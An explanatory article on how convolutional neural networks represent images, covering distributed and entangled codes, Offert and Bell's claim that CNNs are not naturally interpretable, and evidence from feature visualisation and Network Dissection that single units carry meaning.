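# Distributed and entangled representations in convolutional neural networks, and whether they are naturally interpretable

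## How a convolutional network represents an image

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning system that passes an image through a series of layers of simple arithmetic to compute an answer about it, such as the name of the object it shows. CNNs became the standard tool of computer vision after 2012. Engineers choose the number and kinds of layers, and training on labelled examples sets the weights, the millions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. Nobody assigns a meaning to any weight, so anyone who wants to know why a network labelled a picture "dog", or what else it would label "dog", has to work out afterwards what the numbers inside it represent. Researchers disagree about how far this is possible, and about whether a trained CNN can be interpreted as it is or only with tools that add some structure of their own.

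### From pixels to a label

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky et al., 2012) described AlexNet, a CNN with 60 million weights that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its design is simple by later standards, which makes it a good example for tracing how a CNN processes an image.

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of 227 by 227 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer is convolutional, so it slides a set of filters across the grid. A filter is a small block of weights. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) illustrates the operation with a 2 × 2 filter on a 3 × 3 input. The filter fits in four positions, so the output is 2 × 2. If each row of the input is 0, 1, 0 (a bright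 vertical line on a dark ground) and the filter has −1 down its left column and 1 down its right, the sum is 2 in the two left-hand positions and −2 in the two right-hand ones. This filter gives a positive value where dark turns to light from left to right, and a negative value where light turns to dark.

The network then applies the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so 2 and −2 become 2 and 0. The ReLU keeps the network from being equivalent to one large weighted sum, as it would be if its layers only multiplied and added, however many there were.

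AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. Each filter moves across the image four pixels at a time and produces a 55 × 55 map of values, called a channel. The layer outputs 290,400 numbers using fewer than 35,000 weights, whereas a layer with a separate weight from every pixel value to every output would need about 45 billion. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* attributes this reduction to local connectivity (each output depends on a small patch of the input) and weight sharing (the same filter applies at every location).

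Because one filter produces the whole channel, it is natural to treat the channel as a single unit that responds more strongly at some positions than at others. Many papers call this unit a neuron. Krizhevsky et al. instead count each position in each channel as a separate neuron, which is how they get 500,000 neurons for AlexNet.

After some of its convolutional layers, AlexNet applies max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of a channel. This shrinks the first layer's maps from 55 × 55 to 27 × 27, so some detail about exact position is lost and each filter in the next layer covers a larger piece of the photograph. Each of these filters also spans many channels (48 of the 96 in AlexNet, because its designers split the network between two graphics processors), so it computes a weighted combination of first-layer units over a small neighbourhood. Repeating this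 over several layers allows elaborate patterns to build up from simple ones. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a study of ways to display the inside of a CNN, shows edges in the early layers of GoogLeNet, another such network, and more complicated shapes and parts of objects in the later ones.

The last part of the network is the classifier. In AlexNet, it consists of layers in which every output depends on every input. The final layer produces 1,000 scores, one per class, each a weighted sum of the values in the layer before. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Training repeatedly compares the probabilities with the correct label, calculates how much each weight in the network contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. In the standard procedure, the error depends only on the network's final output, and not on whether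 a unit in the middle of the network matches a word that people use.

### Units as axes

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes a layer's output as a three-dimensional block of numbers. Two dimensions give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel. A column through the block at one position contains one value from every unit. This list of values, called the activation vector, is all that the layer passes on about that position. In AlexNet's first layer the vector has 96 entries, so it is a point in a space with 96 axes, one for each unit. A space with two axes behaves in much the same way for present purposes and can be drawn on paper.

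The axes of a layer's activation space correspond to individual units, but they are only some of the directions in that space. A direction is a weighted combination of units, such as one half of unit 12 plus one half of unit 40. A single unit is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. The next layer's filters compute weighted combinations, so they can use a property that lies along a direction combining several units as easily as one that has its own unit. However, the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives the axes a special role. Whether this is enough to make training align properties with the axes is an empirical question.

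A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. Some features have an easy name, such as "floppy ear", though *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear units that appear to differ in droop, length and surroundings. Other features look familiar but have no name. The paper's example is the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

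### Local, distributed and entangled codes

The simplest way to store features is a local code, in which each feature has its own unit. *Representation Learning for Weakly Supervised Relation Extraction* (2021), drawing on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, notes that such a code is easy to understand and can be written by hand. But it uses units inefficiently. Ten units can distinguish only ten kinds of image if each stands for one kind and only one can be on at a time, but they can distinguish 1,024 if they can be on or off in any combination. This counting argument is central to *Representation Learning* (2012), a review that contrasts the one-unit-at-a-time code of most clustering methods with "distributed" codes, in which many units are active together.

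The word "distributed" has caused some confusion because authors use it for several arrangements. Hinton defines it as a many-to-many relation between concepts and neurons. As Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) explain in *Making Sense of CNNs*, this means that a pattern over several neurons encodes one concept, and that one neuron helps encode several concepts. In a narrower sense, a representation is distributed if many units carry one feature, and entangled if several features affect the same units, so that no unit can be read alone. Either can occur without the other. If "dog" raises units 1 and 2 equally and nothing else affects them, the feature is distributed, but each unit can still be read alone. If "dog" and "car" both raise unit 1 and affect no other unit, neither feature is distributed, but they are entangled, because a high value in unit 1 could come from either one.

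Usually both happen together, and then it matters a good deal how they happen. Take a layer with two units and consider their values before the ReLU. Let "dog" lie along the direction (1, 1) and "car" along (1, −1). Every degree of dog in the image adds 1 to both units, while every degree of car adds 1 to the first unit and subtracts 1 from the second. For an image with dog at strength 3 and car at strength 1:

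- unit 1 = 3 + 1 = 4
- unit 2 = 3 − 1 = 2

A value of 4 in unit 1 could come from this image, from one with dog at 4 and no car, or from one with car at 4 and no dog. Unit 2 alone is also ambiguous. With both values, half the sum is 3, the strength of the dog, and half the difference is 1, the strength of the car. The same calculation recovers any pair of strengths, so this distributed, entangled code loses no information even though neither unit can be interpreted alone.

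The reason is that the two directions are at right angles (1 × 1 + 1 × −1 = 0). Apart from scale and a change of sign, this is a local code rotated by 45 degrees. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same construction to argue that such mixed responses result from the choice of axes and disappear when the axes are rotated back. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls it a "trivial" kind of distributed representation for the same reason. The example also does not involve superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offer superposition as an explanation of polysemantic units, which respond strongly to several unrelated features, but the dog-and-car layer has such units without superposition.

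The qualification "before the ReLU" matters because the ReLU can make two different images indistinguishable. With dog at 1 and car at 3, the units take the values 4 and −2, which the ReLU turns into 4 and 0. An image with dog and car both at 2 also gives 4 and 0. A third unit with the value "car minus dog" would keep the two images distinct, since it is positive exactly when the second unit is negative. A slanted code can therefore survive the ReLU, but it needs extra units.

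The example is also simplified in that it assumes the two directions are known, whereas in a trained network they are unknown. Rotating the dog and car directions together by another 20 degrees gives a new pair of readings that preserves the information just as completely, though neither reading now means "dog" or "car". Preserving information is therefore not enough to identify the right directions, and finding them requires a further assumption about what features are like.

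Even when a property can be read reliably from a set of units, this can mislead us about which features they represent. Olah discusses a code with one unit for each combination of colour and shape, such as red square or blue circle. If you add up the units for the red shapes, you can reliably tell from the total whether the object is red. In his view, it would still be wrong to say the code has a feature "red", because it contains only pairs. Whether a code counts as distributed also depends on what one takes the features to be. If each colour and each shape has its own unit instead, "red" is local but the red square is spread over two units, and many machine-learning authors would call that distributed too.

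As for real networks, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, a survey of work on CNNs, state that a filter in a high layer usually represents a mixture of patterns, and give the case of one that responds to both the head and the tail of an object. This is milder than dog and car, as heads and tails at least belong to the same animals. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) attempts a measurement. It takes 10,000 directions that a decomposition method extracted from the last layer before the classifier in ResNet50, a widely used CNN, and gives each a Hoyer score,

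(√n − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where n is the number of units, ‖d‖₁ the sum of the absolute weights in the direction d, and ‖d‖₂ its length. In the two-unit layer, (1, 0) scores 1 and (1, 1) scores 0. The ResNet50 directions vary widely. Some score near 1 and others much lower, with no clear relation to how complex the feature is.

A score near 1 is weaker evidence of a local code than it may seem, because the layer has 2,048 units. At that width, a direction spread evenly over two units scores 0.99, and one spread over a hundred scores about 0.80. The scores also describe the directions that the method extracted, which may not be the network's own features. They do suggest that the network neither assigns one meaning to each unit nor spreads every feature across all units.

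### Dataset bias, inductive bias and cue preference

Writing on machine vision uses the word "bias" for at least three things, the most familiar being a skewed dataset. Zhang and Zhu describe a CNN that estimated attributes of faces, including whether the person wore lipstick. When researchers masked the mouth or pasted in a different one, the lipstick score hardly changed. The network had relied on other parts of the face because lipstick tended to appear with them in the training photographs.

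An inductive bias is an assumption, built into an architecture or training method, that shapes how a network generalises to new data. Every learning system needs some. The obvious examples in a CNN are local connectivity, which assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together, and weight sharing, which assumes that a pattern is worth detecting in the same way wherever it occurs. Both are part of the architecture, so changing the dataset does not remove them.

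People also call a network biased when it prefers one visual cue over another. Texture bias, for example, is the tendency to classify an object by its surface pattern when that pattern conflicts with its shape. The term describes behaviour, whose cause could be the training photographs, the architecture, or both. "Perceptual bias", the gap between how people expect a vision system to represent the world and how it does, uses "bias" mainly in the sense of inductive bias.

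### The networks behind the evidence

Most of the evidence comes from a few architectures, usually with weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. VGG, from the University of Oxford, and GoogLeNet, from Google, both followed AlexNet in 2014. VGG has up to 19 layers of weights. GoogLeNet, later renamed Inception v1, applies filters of several sizes in parallel. ResNet (2015) adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes much deeper networks trainable. ConvNeXt (2022) is a CNN with design choices borrowed from transformers.

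*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses GoogLeNet because that network's neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", so a clear result there may not hold for VGG or ResNet. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* likewise warns that the mix of local and distributed features in ResNet50 might differ in other architectures.

Many of the leading vision encoders (networks that turn images into vectors for other systems to use) are now transformers, and some recent evidence comes from them. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets information pass between any two of them, however far apart. Each patch has an activation vector whose axes are the units, so the geometry of directions applies unchanged. But a vision transformer largely lacks the local filters of a convolutional network, so findings about the inductive biases of convolution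 may not carry over.

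## The claim that convolutional networks are not naturally interpretable

In 2020 the media scholar Fabian Offert and the art historian Peter Bell published *Perceptual Bias and Technical Metapictures*, an essay on how critics of machine vision should examine CNNs. They concluded that these networks are not "naturally interpretable" and lean towards "a distributed, entangled, deeply non-human way of representing the world". They took most of their technical findings from others and contributed an argument about what those findings mean for anyone who inspects a network by making pictures of what its units respond to.

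### Why better datasets would not be enough

When Offert and Bell wrote, public criticism of machine vision was mostly about training data. ImageNet had taken its categories from WordNet, a database of English words. These included labels such as "terrorist", which do little harm in a dictionary but which an image dataset has to illustrate with photographs of people. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew attention to such categories, which were removed from ImageNet after a public outcry.

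Offert and Bell agree with this criticism but think that repairing the dataset would leave a second problem, which they call perceptual bias. They define a vision system's perceptual topology as the set of inductive biases that determine how it can represent the visual world, and perceptual bias as the gap between this topology and people's reasonable expectations. The gap therefore depends on the people as well as the network, and could shrink without any change to the network if people's expectations became more accurate.

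To see why the gap might matter, suppose a company finds that its face classifier makes more errors on people with dark skin, so it adds photographs of them and retrains the network. The error rates even out, but the engineers still cannot say what the new network relies on, because its filters may combine parts of faces in ways that nobody would guess. They then check it with a tool that makes pictures of what the units respond to and is designed to turn strange patterns into familiar faces. The pictures reassure them, but only because the tool made the patterns look familiar. Offert and Bell fear that fixing datasets will increase trust in this way while deeper failures continue.

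This argument places the problem in the architecture and training method, but Offert and Bell's definition causes some difficulty here. Inductive biases exist before a network has processed any photographs, whereas a trained network's features come from both those biases and the photographs. Finding a strange feature therefore does not tell us which of the two produced it. To find out, one would have to train the same architecture on different pictures, or different architectures on the same pictures, and Offert and Bell do neither.

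Offert has kept the same general position as the technology has changed. With Leonardo Impett, a digital humanities scholar at Cambridge, he has turned from convolution to embedding, the conversion of images and texts into vectors that a computer can compare. In the abstract of their conference talk *Vector Media*, Impett and Offert (2025) locate bias in "the logic of representation itself" as well as in what a model represents. Their book of the same name came out in April 2026, according to the Cambridge Faculty of English. The bookseller Abbey's says it proposes a critical study of vector spaces to complement the criticism of datasets.

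### Illegible patterns and scattered objects

Offert and Bell describe two forms of perceptual bias, both of which emerge from feature visualisation. This technique starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a chosen unit respond more strongly. Without other constraints, it almost always produces a fine, high-frequency pattern that activates the unit very strongly but in which people can make out neither structure nor content. Offert and Bell call this bias syntactic because it concerns the image's form rather than its meaning. They think it shows up as texture bias in CNNs, and they class the patterns as adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit the network's sensitivity to details that mean nothing to people.

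The link to texture bias is weaker than they suggest. People easily recognise a texture such as fur or bark, so a network that relied on it would be using a legible cue. The illegible patterns show that a unit can respond to inputs that people cannot read, but not that such inputs drive the unit when the network processes an ordinary photograph.

Making the pictures smoother does not remove the semantic form of the bias. Pictures of units in the higher layers often mix several things. Offert and Bell regard some of this mixing as harmless. For example, a unit that has to recognise dogs from every side will produce a composite of several views, which they compare to a Cubist painting. But they think the entanglement goes further, because all units play some role in every prediction, even if only by passing on a zero. In their account, a CNN therefore "dissolves" concepts as it learns them.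 It spreads the aspects of an object across different units, which it reuses for other objects, so its representation of the object lacks the spatial coherence that people expect. Offert and Bell add that this scattering is what enables the network to recognise whole objects.

The step from "all units play a role" to "concepts are entangled" does not hold. Suppose a layer has three units, which respond only to dogs, only to cars and only to trees, and suppose the next layer computes

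score for "dog" = dog unit − ½ × car unit − ½ × tree unit.

A photograph of a dog gives the values 3, 0 and 0, and a score of 3. The two zeros affect the score, which would fall to 2 if the car unit had the value 2. Every unit therefore contributes to every prediction, even though the code is perfectly local and easy to interpret. Showing entanglement requires evidence that a single unit responds to several features.

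Reusing a unit for several objects does not establish entanglement either. If a network has a wheel unit and uses it for cars, bicycles and prams, then "car" is spread over several units and one of them also serves other objects, but the wheel unit is still easy to interpret. A unit that responded to both wheels and cats' faces would be better evidence against natural interpretability.

Offert and Bell look for that kind of evidence in earlier experiments. They take a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues to suggest that the entanglement is "inevitable and absolute", but they also cite work by Bau and colleagues that found some architectures less entangled than others. If the degree of entanglement varies between networks, it cannot be absolute in all of them, and whether it is inevitable depends on how far it can fall. Citing Locatello and colleagues (2019), Offert and Bell settle on the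 more moderate claim that units will generally match meaningful concepts only with considerable added supervision or further inductive biases.

### Whether a legible picture is a less faithful one

The unconstrained pictures are illegible, so people who use feature visualisation add constraints. Some people penalise high frequencies, blur the image between steps, or shift it by a few pixels so that only patterns that survive the shift can grow. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues introduced a stronger method, which confines the search to images from a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. The results look like pictures of things because the generator hardly produces anything else.

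Offert and Bell argue that every constraint that makes the picture easier to read also makes it less faithful to the network. A picture that looks like noise is close to the network, but people can't learn anything from it. When people can recognise an object in the picture, the object's form comes from the tool. Offert and Bell state as a law that a picture's capacity to represent the network is inversely proportional to its legibility.

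The idea goes back to Offert's short 2017 paper, *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*. He argued that any picture of a network's internal state has already gone through two rounds of "pre-interpretation" before a person looks at it. One reduces a space of many dimensions to at most three, and the other adds constraints that favour natural-looking images. He called the internal states "non-concepts" because people can describe them only in terms of other things. His clearest example comes from language models of the time, which solved analogies such as "what is to woman what king is to man" by arithmetic on word vectors. The exact answer is a point in the space, and if no word lies there, the program returns the nearest words, none of which is the answer. Offert advised showing many images of an internal state rather than a single one.

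Part of the supposed law can be made exact. Let *a*(*x*) be the activation of a unit for an image *x*, and let *R*(*x*) measure how unnatural the image looks. Constrained visualisation searches for the image that maximises

*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*),

where λ sets the strength of the constraint. At λ = 0 only the activation counts. As λ grows, the activation of the best image can fall or stay the same, but it cannot rise. Offert and Bell are therefore right that legibility has a price, at least when the search finds the true maximum, which in practice it may not.

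But the more legible image activates the unit less, and it takes a further step to call this a loss of faithfulness. If we want to know which of all possible inputs activates the unit most, the noise is the better answer. If we want to know which photographs the unit responds to, an image that resembles no photograph may be the less faithful of the two. Offert and Bell do not separate these questions or measure legibility or faithfulness, so "inversely proportional" describes a tendency they infer from how the methods work. The inference is strongest for the generator, because any detail it would have produced for every unit is not evidence about this one.

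They propose that we stop treating these pictures as traces of the network, in the way that a photograph is a trace of light. They call a feature visualisation a "technical metapicture", a picture about machine vision that mainly shows the limits of making it visible. The term "metapicture" comes from the image theorist W. J. T. Mitchell, who used it for pictures about pictures, such as Velázquez's *Las Meninas*, in which the painter stands before a canvas whose front we cannot see. A feature visualisation has to be interpreted twice, first by the engineer who chooses the constraints and then by the viewer.

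To explain why these limits cannot be overcome, Offert and Bell draw on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1974 that we could know all the facts about a creature's functional states and still not know what its experience is like. They infer an "irreconcilable difference" between the human and the machine perspective. Nagel's argument fits poorly here because it is about conscious experience, which the debate over CNNs does not require them to have. Interpreting a network means finding out what its units respond to and how they affect the output. These are facts about function, and Nagel's argument allows that an outside observer could learn all of them.

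### The fence and the sunglasses

Offert and Bell also want to use feature visualisation. They made pictures for several output units of InceptionV3, a successor of GoogLeNet trained on the 2012 competition version of ImageNet, and selected by hand those that revealed something unexpected about the dataset.

The picture for the class "fence" contained the geometry of a fence and also suggestions of people. Offert and Bell went through the class's 1,300 training photographs and found that a small number show people confined behind fences. They concluded that the classifier would treat an image of a person behind a fence as more fence-like. When they ran one such photograph through Google's reverse image search, Google returned the Wikipedia entry on chain-link fencing, even though the person in the photograph is far more prominent than the fence. They thought the search engine was probably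 connected to ImageNet, but granted that nobody outside Google could verify this.

For "sunglass", the picture combined glasses with parts of bodies and with mirrored landscapes. This combination also came from the photographs, many of which are close-ups of sunglasses reflecting the surroundings or the photographer. Offert and Bell had first taken the landscapes for deserts, but the photographs did not support this. They call the deserts a "chimera" that shows how much a viewer reads into such a picture.

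The case study is useful, but it does not fit the theory well. All the pictures are of output units, and training assigns each output unit to one class. The last layer of a classifier is therefore a local code by design, so its pictures cannot show whether units in the middle of the network are entangled. The people in the fence picture are also evidence against a strict trade-off between legibility and faithfulness. Offert and Bell used mild constraints, mainly random shifts and a smoothing filter, which contain no information about people or fences. The suggestion of people must have come from the network or from the viewers' imagination, and the photographs support the first explanation. For the deserts, they support the second. Offert and Bell could check both cases because they had the training images.

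That check is not always possible. In his 2017 paper, Offert discussed pictures that the researcher Gabriel Goh had made from Yahoo's filter for pornographic images. The ones the filter rated least pornographic looked pastoral, with hills and streams. Goh suspected that Yahoo had trained the filter using landscapes as examples of harmless images. Yahoo had released the filter without its training data, so this remained a guess.

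The conclusions about behaviour are weaker than those about the dataset. To establish that people raise InceptionV3's score for fences, one could add people to many pictures of fences and measure the change. The Google search involved a single photograph, and any system that matched the wire mesh might have returned the same page. Offert himself later criticised this kind of evidence in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (Offert and Dhaliwal, 2024), a commentary on how humanities scholars study AI. It objects to "n=1 experiments", in which critics use one input and one output to discredit a whole system. Its example is the extra fingers that image generators used to draw, which many critics treated as a deep flaw until newer models stopped drawing them. Offert and Dhaliwal have chatbots and image generators in mind, but the objection applies equally to one reverse image search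 and a handful of selected classes.

### What "interpretable" means

Whether CNNs are naturally interpretable depends on what the phrase means, and Offert and Bell do not define it. Lipton had already complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that papers call models interpretable or uninterpretable without saying in which sense. He distinguished three kinds of transparency from explanations given after the fact.

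A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. CNNs fail this test. AlexNet's first layer computes 290,400 values with 363 multiplications each, or about 105 million in total. At one multiplication per second, a person working nonstop would need more than three years to compute this layer for one photograph. But CNNs fail only because of their size. A CNN in which every unit had a single obvious meaning would take just as long, and Lipton points out that a long enough list of simple rules fails the test too.

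Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether we can prove that it will reach a unique solution. Deep networks lack this too, whether or not their units are readable.

Decomposability is closer to what Offert and Bell deny. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In a decomposable CNN, one could say what any unit stands for. Entanglement would prevent this even in a very small network, as in the two-unit layer where "dog" and "car" each changed both values.

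Lipton's remaining category is post-hoc explanation, which gives people useful information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. This category includes feature visualisation and the reasons people give for their own decisions. Lipton notes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. He warns that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but misleading, and he asks anyone who offers one to state its purpose and show that the explanation achieves it.

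The word "naturally" adds to decomposability the condition that people can read the network without changing it and without structure supplied by the tool they use. Taken to the extreme, this condition would make the claim trivial, because nobody can understand a vector with 2,048 entries just by looking at it, and every method of reading a network supplies some structure, if only a way of displaying numbers. The claim therefore depends on how much the tool supplies. Listing the photographs that most activate a unit adds little beyond the choice of photographs and the decision to look at single units. A method that searches for directions adds an assumption about what features are like, and a generator adds a repertoire of realistic images. A network that people could read only with a generator would support Offert and Bell's claim much better than one they could read from a list of photographs.

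### Five questions in one claim

These distinctions divide the claim that CNNs are not naturally interpretable into five questions. The questions can have different answers, and different experiments provide evidence about them.

1. *Does meaning line up with single units?* This is a question about the network's code. It requires measuring what each unit responds to over many images, and comparing the units with other directions in the same layer. If the units do no better than directions chosen at random, nothing favours reading a network unit by unit.

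2. *Can people read the units or directions?* A direction might isolate one feature that people are unable to recognise or name. Conversely, a name does not guarantee that people have understood a direction. Impett and Offert (2023), in *There Is a Digital Art History*, worked with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, in which any phrase picks out a direction. They scored 10,000 street-level photographs of Paris against the phrase "a photo of Paris". Landmarks and grand boulevards scored highest and the outskirts much lower, so the direction tracks a tourist's image of the city. The phrase alone would not have told anyone this.

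3. *Do legible pictures mislead?* Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, looked at a related kind of picture, the saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. She had 33 participants mark where they saw things such as a snake in a painting, and then rank the maps that seven methods had produced from CLIP. The participants agreed well on concrete things. On Kendall's W, a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, they reached 0.71 for the snake, but they diverged widely on "lustful". Schneider concludes that the legibility of a map "does not imply epistemic transparency". This supports Offert and Bell's warning in principle. Her rankings, however, measure whether a map matches what people marked, and a method that ignored the model and simply outlined objects could do well on that. Finding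 out how often legible pictures mislead requires a test in which people use the picture to predict what the network will do.

4. *Are the network's cues foreign to people?* "Non-human" could mean that people cannot perceive a cue, or that they perceive it perfectly well but would not rely on it. Impett and Offert mention an object-recognition model that tended to confuse birds with aeroplanes, and suggest as the reason that people often photograph both against the sky. Anyone can understand this mistake. It shows a reliance on visual correlation without any knowledge of what birds are, which is a shortcoming but not an alien way of seeing. The illegible noise patterns would be alien, if the network turned out to rely on something like them in ordinary photographs.

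5. *Is any of this inevitable?* Offert and Bell deliberately leave aside changes to the network itself, and they give three reasons. Companies had no clear incentive to build resistance to bias into their models, thousands of networks of the existing kind were already in use, and researchers did not yet know how to control the inductive biases of vision systems. These are good reasons for an auditor to study networks as they are. They are also reasons about the state of the industry in 2020, and they leave open whether a CNN trained or designed differently could be as accurate and easier to read.

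## The case that single units carry meaning

Researchers can measure whether single units carry meaning, and the evidence that they do is stronger than Offert and Bell's essay suggests. In the 2013 paper that the essay relies on, Szegedy and colleagues compared images by eye. Later researchers scored units against labelled images, rotated the axes of a layer, and switched units off to see what the network could no longer do.

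### Units that detect objects

Some units respond so consistently to one kind of thing that people can look at the images that activate them most and suggest a name. Researchers led by Bolei Zhou noticed this in a CNN that they had trained to classify scenes, such as "kitchen" and "living room". Some of its units responded to particular objects, even though the training categories were scenes, and unit 13 detected table lamps. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) mention this unit along with one for bicycle wheels in an object classifier and one for people in a network that generates videos.

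The best-documented case is an aeroplane unit that Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found in a VGG-16 network trained to classify scenes into 365 categories. Five of these categories concern aviation, including "runway" and "hangar", but none is "aeroplane", and the photographs in the five do not always contain one. Even so, unit 150 in the last convolutional layer responded mainly to aeroplanes. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet, which has classes for airliners and warplanes. They labelled an image an aeroplane whenever the unit's peak value exceeded 23.4, and this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. That is a good score for one of the layer's 512 units in a network trained without aeroplane labels, though a unit that responded partly to open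 sky might also do fairly well.

Curve detectors, which Nick Cammarata and colleagues described in 2020, are a simpler example. Each unit responds to curves near one orientation, so the network needs several to cover the full range. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) mentions curve detectors as units that give a local reading of a continuous property. If so, each unit is easy to describe, but the whole family is needed to represent the full range of orientations.

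Some researchers still believe that units are the right thing to study. De Varda and colleagues report that Cammarata argued in 2026 for studying neurons and circuits (groups of neurons and the weights between them) directly, on the grounds that they are already "clean".

### How Network Dissection names a unit

A few striking units prove little, because a researcher who looks through hundreds will remember the ones that make sense. Bau and colleagues designed Network Dissection, a five-step method, to score every convolutional unit by the same rule.

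1. Assemble images with labels for many concepts. Their collection, Broden, merges several datasets and has 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".
2. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's value at every position. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these values exceed.
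3. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image, filling in the values between positions by interpolation, and mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that the mask and the label share by the number that lie in either. This ratio, intersection over union (IoU), adds up the pixels across the dataset before dividing.
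5. Give the unit the name of its highest-scoring concept, provided that the IoU is above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues score a layer by its number of "unique detectors", meaning the number of different concepts its units detect, so five units that detect "sky" count once.

Suppose that the images contain a million pixels in all. The unit's mask then has about 5,000. If the label "dog" covers 20,000 pixels and 1,500 of them lie in the mask, the two together cover 5,000 + 20,000 − 1,500 = 23,500 pixels, and

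IoU = 1,500 / 23,500 ≈ 0.064.

The unit therefore counts as a dog detector, although 70% of its mask lies on something else and it misses more than 90% of the dog pixels. The standard is low enough that the unit would still count if only 962 of the 5,000 pixels in its mask lay on dogs.

But the highest possible score in this example is also low. A mask of 5,000 pixels that lay entirely on dogs would score only 5,000 / 20,000 = 0.25. A mask placed at random would share about 100 pixels with the label, for an IoU of 0.004. The unit in the example scores fifteen times higher than that, so its preference for dogs is real, even if it is weaker than the name suggests. Bau and colleagues found that using a cut-off other than 0.04 changed how many units counted as detectors but not how networks ranked against each other.

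The method has two limitations that no cut-off would fix. A unit that responds perfectly to something absent from Broden, like the shimmer of sun on water, gets a poor score. And when a unit passes the test for several concepts, the method keeps only the best one, so a unit that responded to both dogs and cars could be counted as a dog detector. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, shows that in GoogLeNet, unit 225 responds to horses and dogs, and unit 759 to jets and white ellipsoids. One can find a common feature in each pair (four-legged animals, smooth white bodies), but a single label hides the mixture. The number of unique detectors is therefore a poor guide to how many units are polysemantic.

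### What people made of the labels

Bau and colleagues used crowd workers to check the names Network Dissection gave to units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Workers had already written short descriptions of each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most, and others had judged whether the descriptions were valid. Units with a valid description counted as interpretable. For each of these units, another group saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and said whether a given phrase described most of those regions. The workers did not know whether a phrase came from a person or from Network Dissection.

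| AlexNet layer | Units with a valid human description | Approval of human descriptions | Approval of Network Dissection's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

People could describe three quarters of the units in the last convolutional layer, and other people mostly agreed with the descriptions. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a network's concepts become entangled as it learns. Later layers were also easier to describe than earlier ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if entanglement grew steadily with depth.

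The automatic labels did worse than the human ones at every layer and did worst in the lowest ones, where Broden has few words for what the units respond to. Zhou and colleagues report 75% approval for automatic object labels in conv5 but only 39% for automatic texture labels, whereas human texture descriptions got 96%. Some disagreements were more about wording than substance. For one conv4 unit, the automatic label was "crosswalk" and the human label was "horizontal lines".

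All these judgements rest on the patches that activate a unit most. If a unit responded strongly to dogs and half as strongly to cars, people would see only dogs in those patches. In later experiments, people had to predict a unit's response, which is a harder test.

### Are units better than random directions?

The case for units so far lacks a comparison with random directions, whose themes might be just as recognisable.

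That is what Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, believed they had found. For a direction *v*, they searched a set of held-out images for those that maximise

⟨φ(*x*), *v*⟩,

where φ(*x*) is the activation vector for the image *x* and the brackets mean that one multiplies matching entries and adds the products. When *v* is a single unit, this picks out the images that activate it most. They compared the images for single units with those for random directions, first in a small network for handwritten digits and then in AlexNet. The images for a random direction had as much in common as the images for a unit. For digits, one direction brought up numerals with a loop at the lower left, and another those with a round stroke at the top. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and not in its axes.

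They judged this by looking at the top images, without computing a score. A random direction can pass such a test even in a perfectly local code. Imagine a layer with one unit each for dogs, cars and trees, and a direction with weights 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 on those units. A photograph that activates only the dog unit, at strength 1, scores 0.9, while one that activates only the car or tree unit at the same strength scores 0.3. If strengths are similar across images, the top images are all dogs and the direction looks like a dog detector. Unlike the dog unit, it also responds to cars and trees, at a third of the strength, but this is visible only in images below the top ones.

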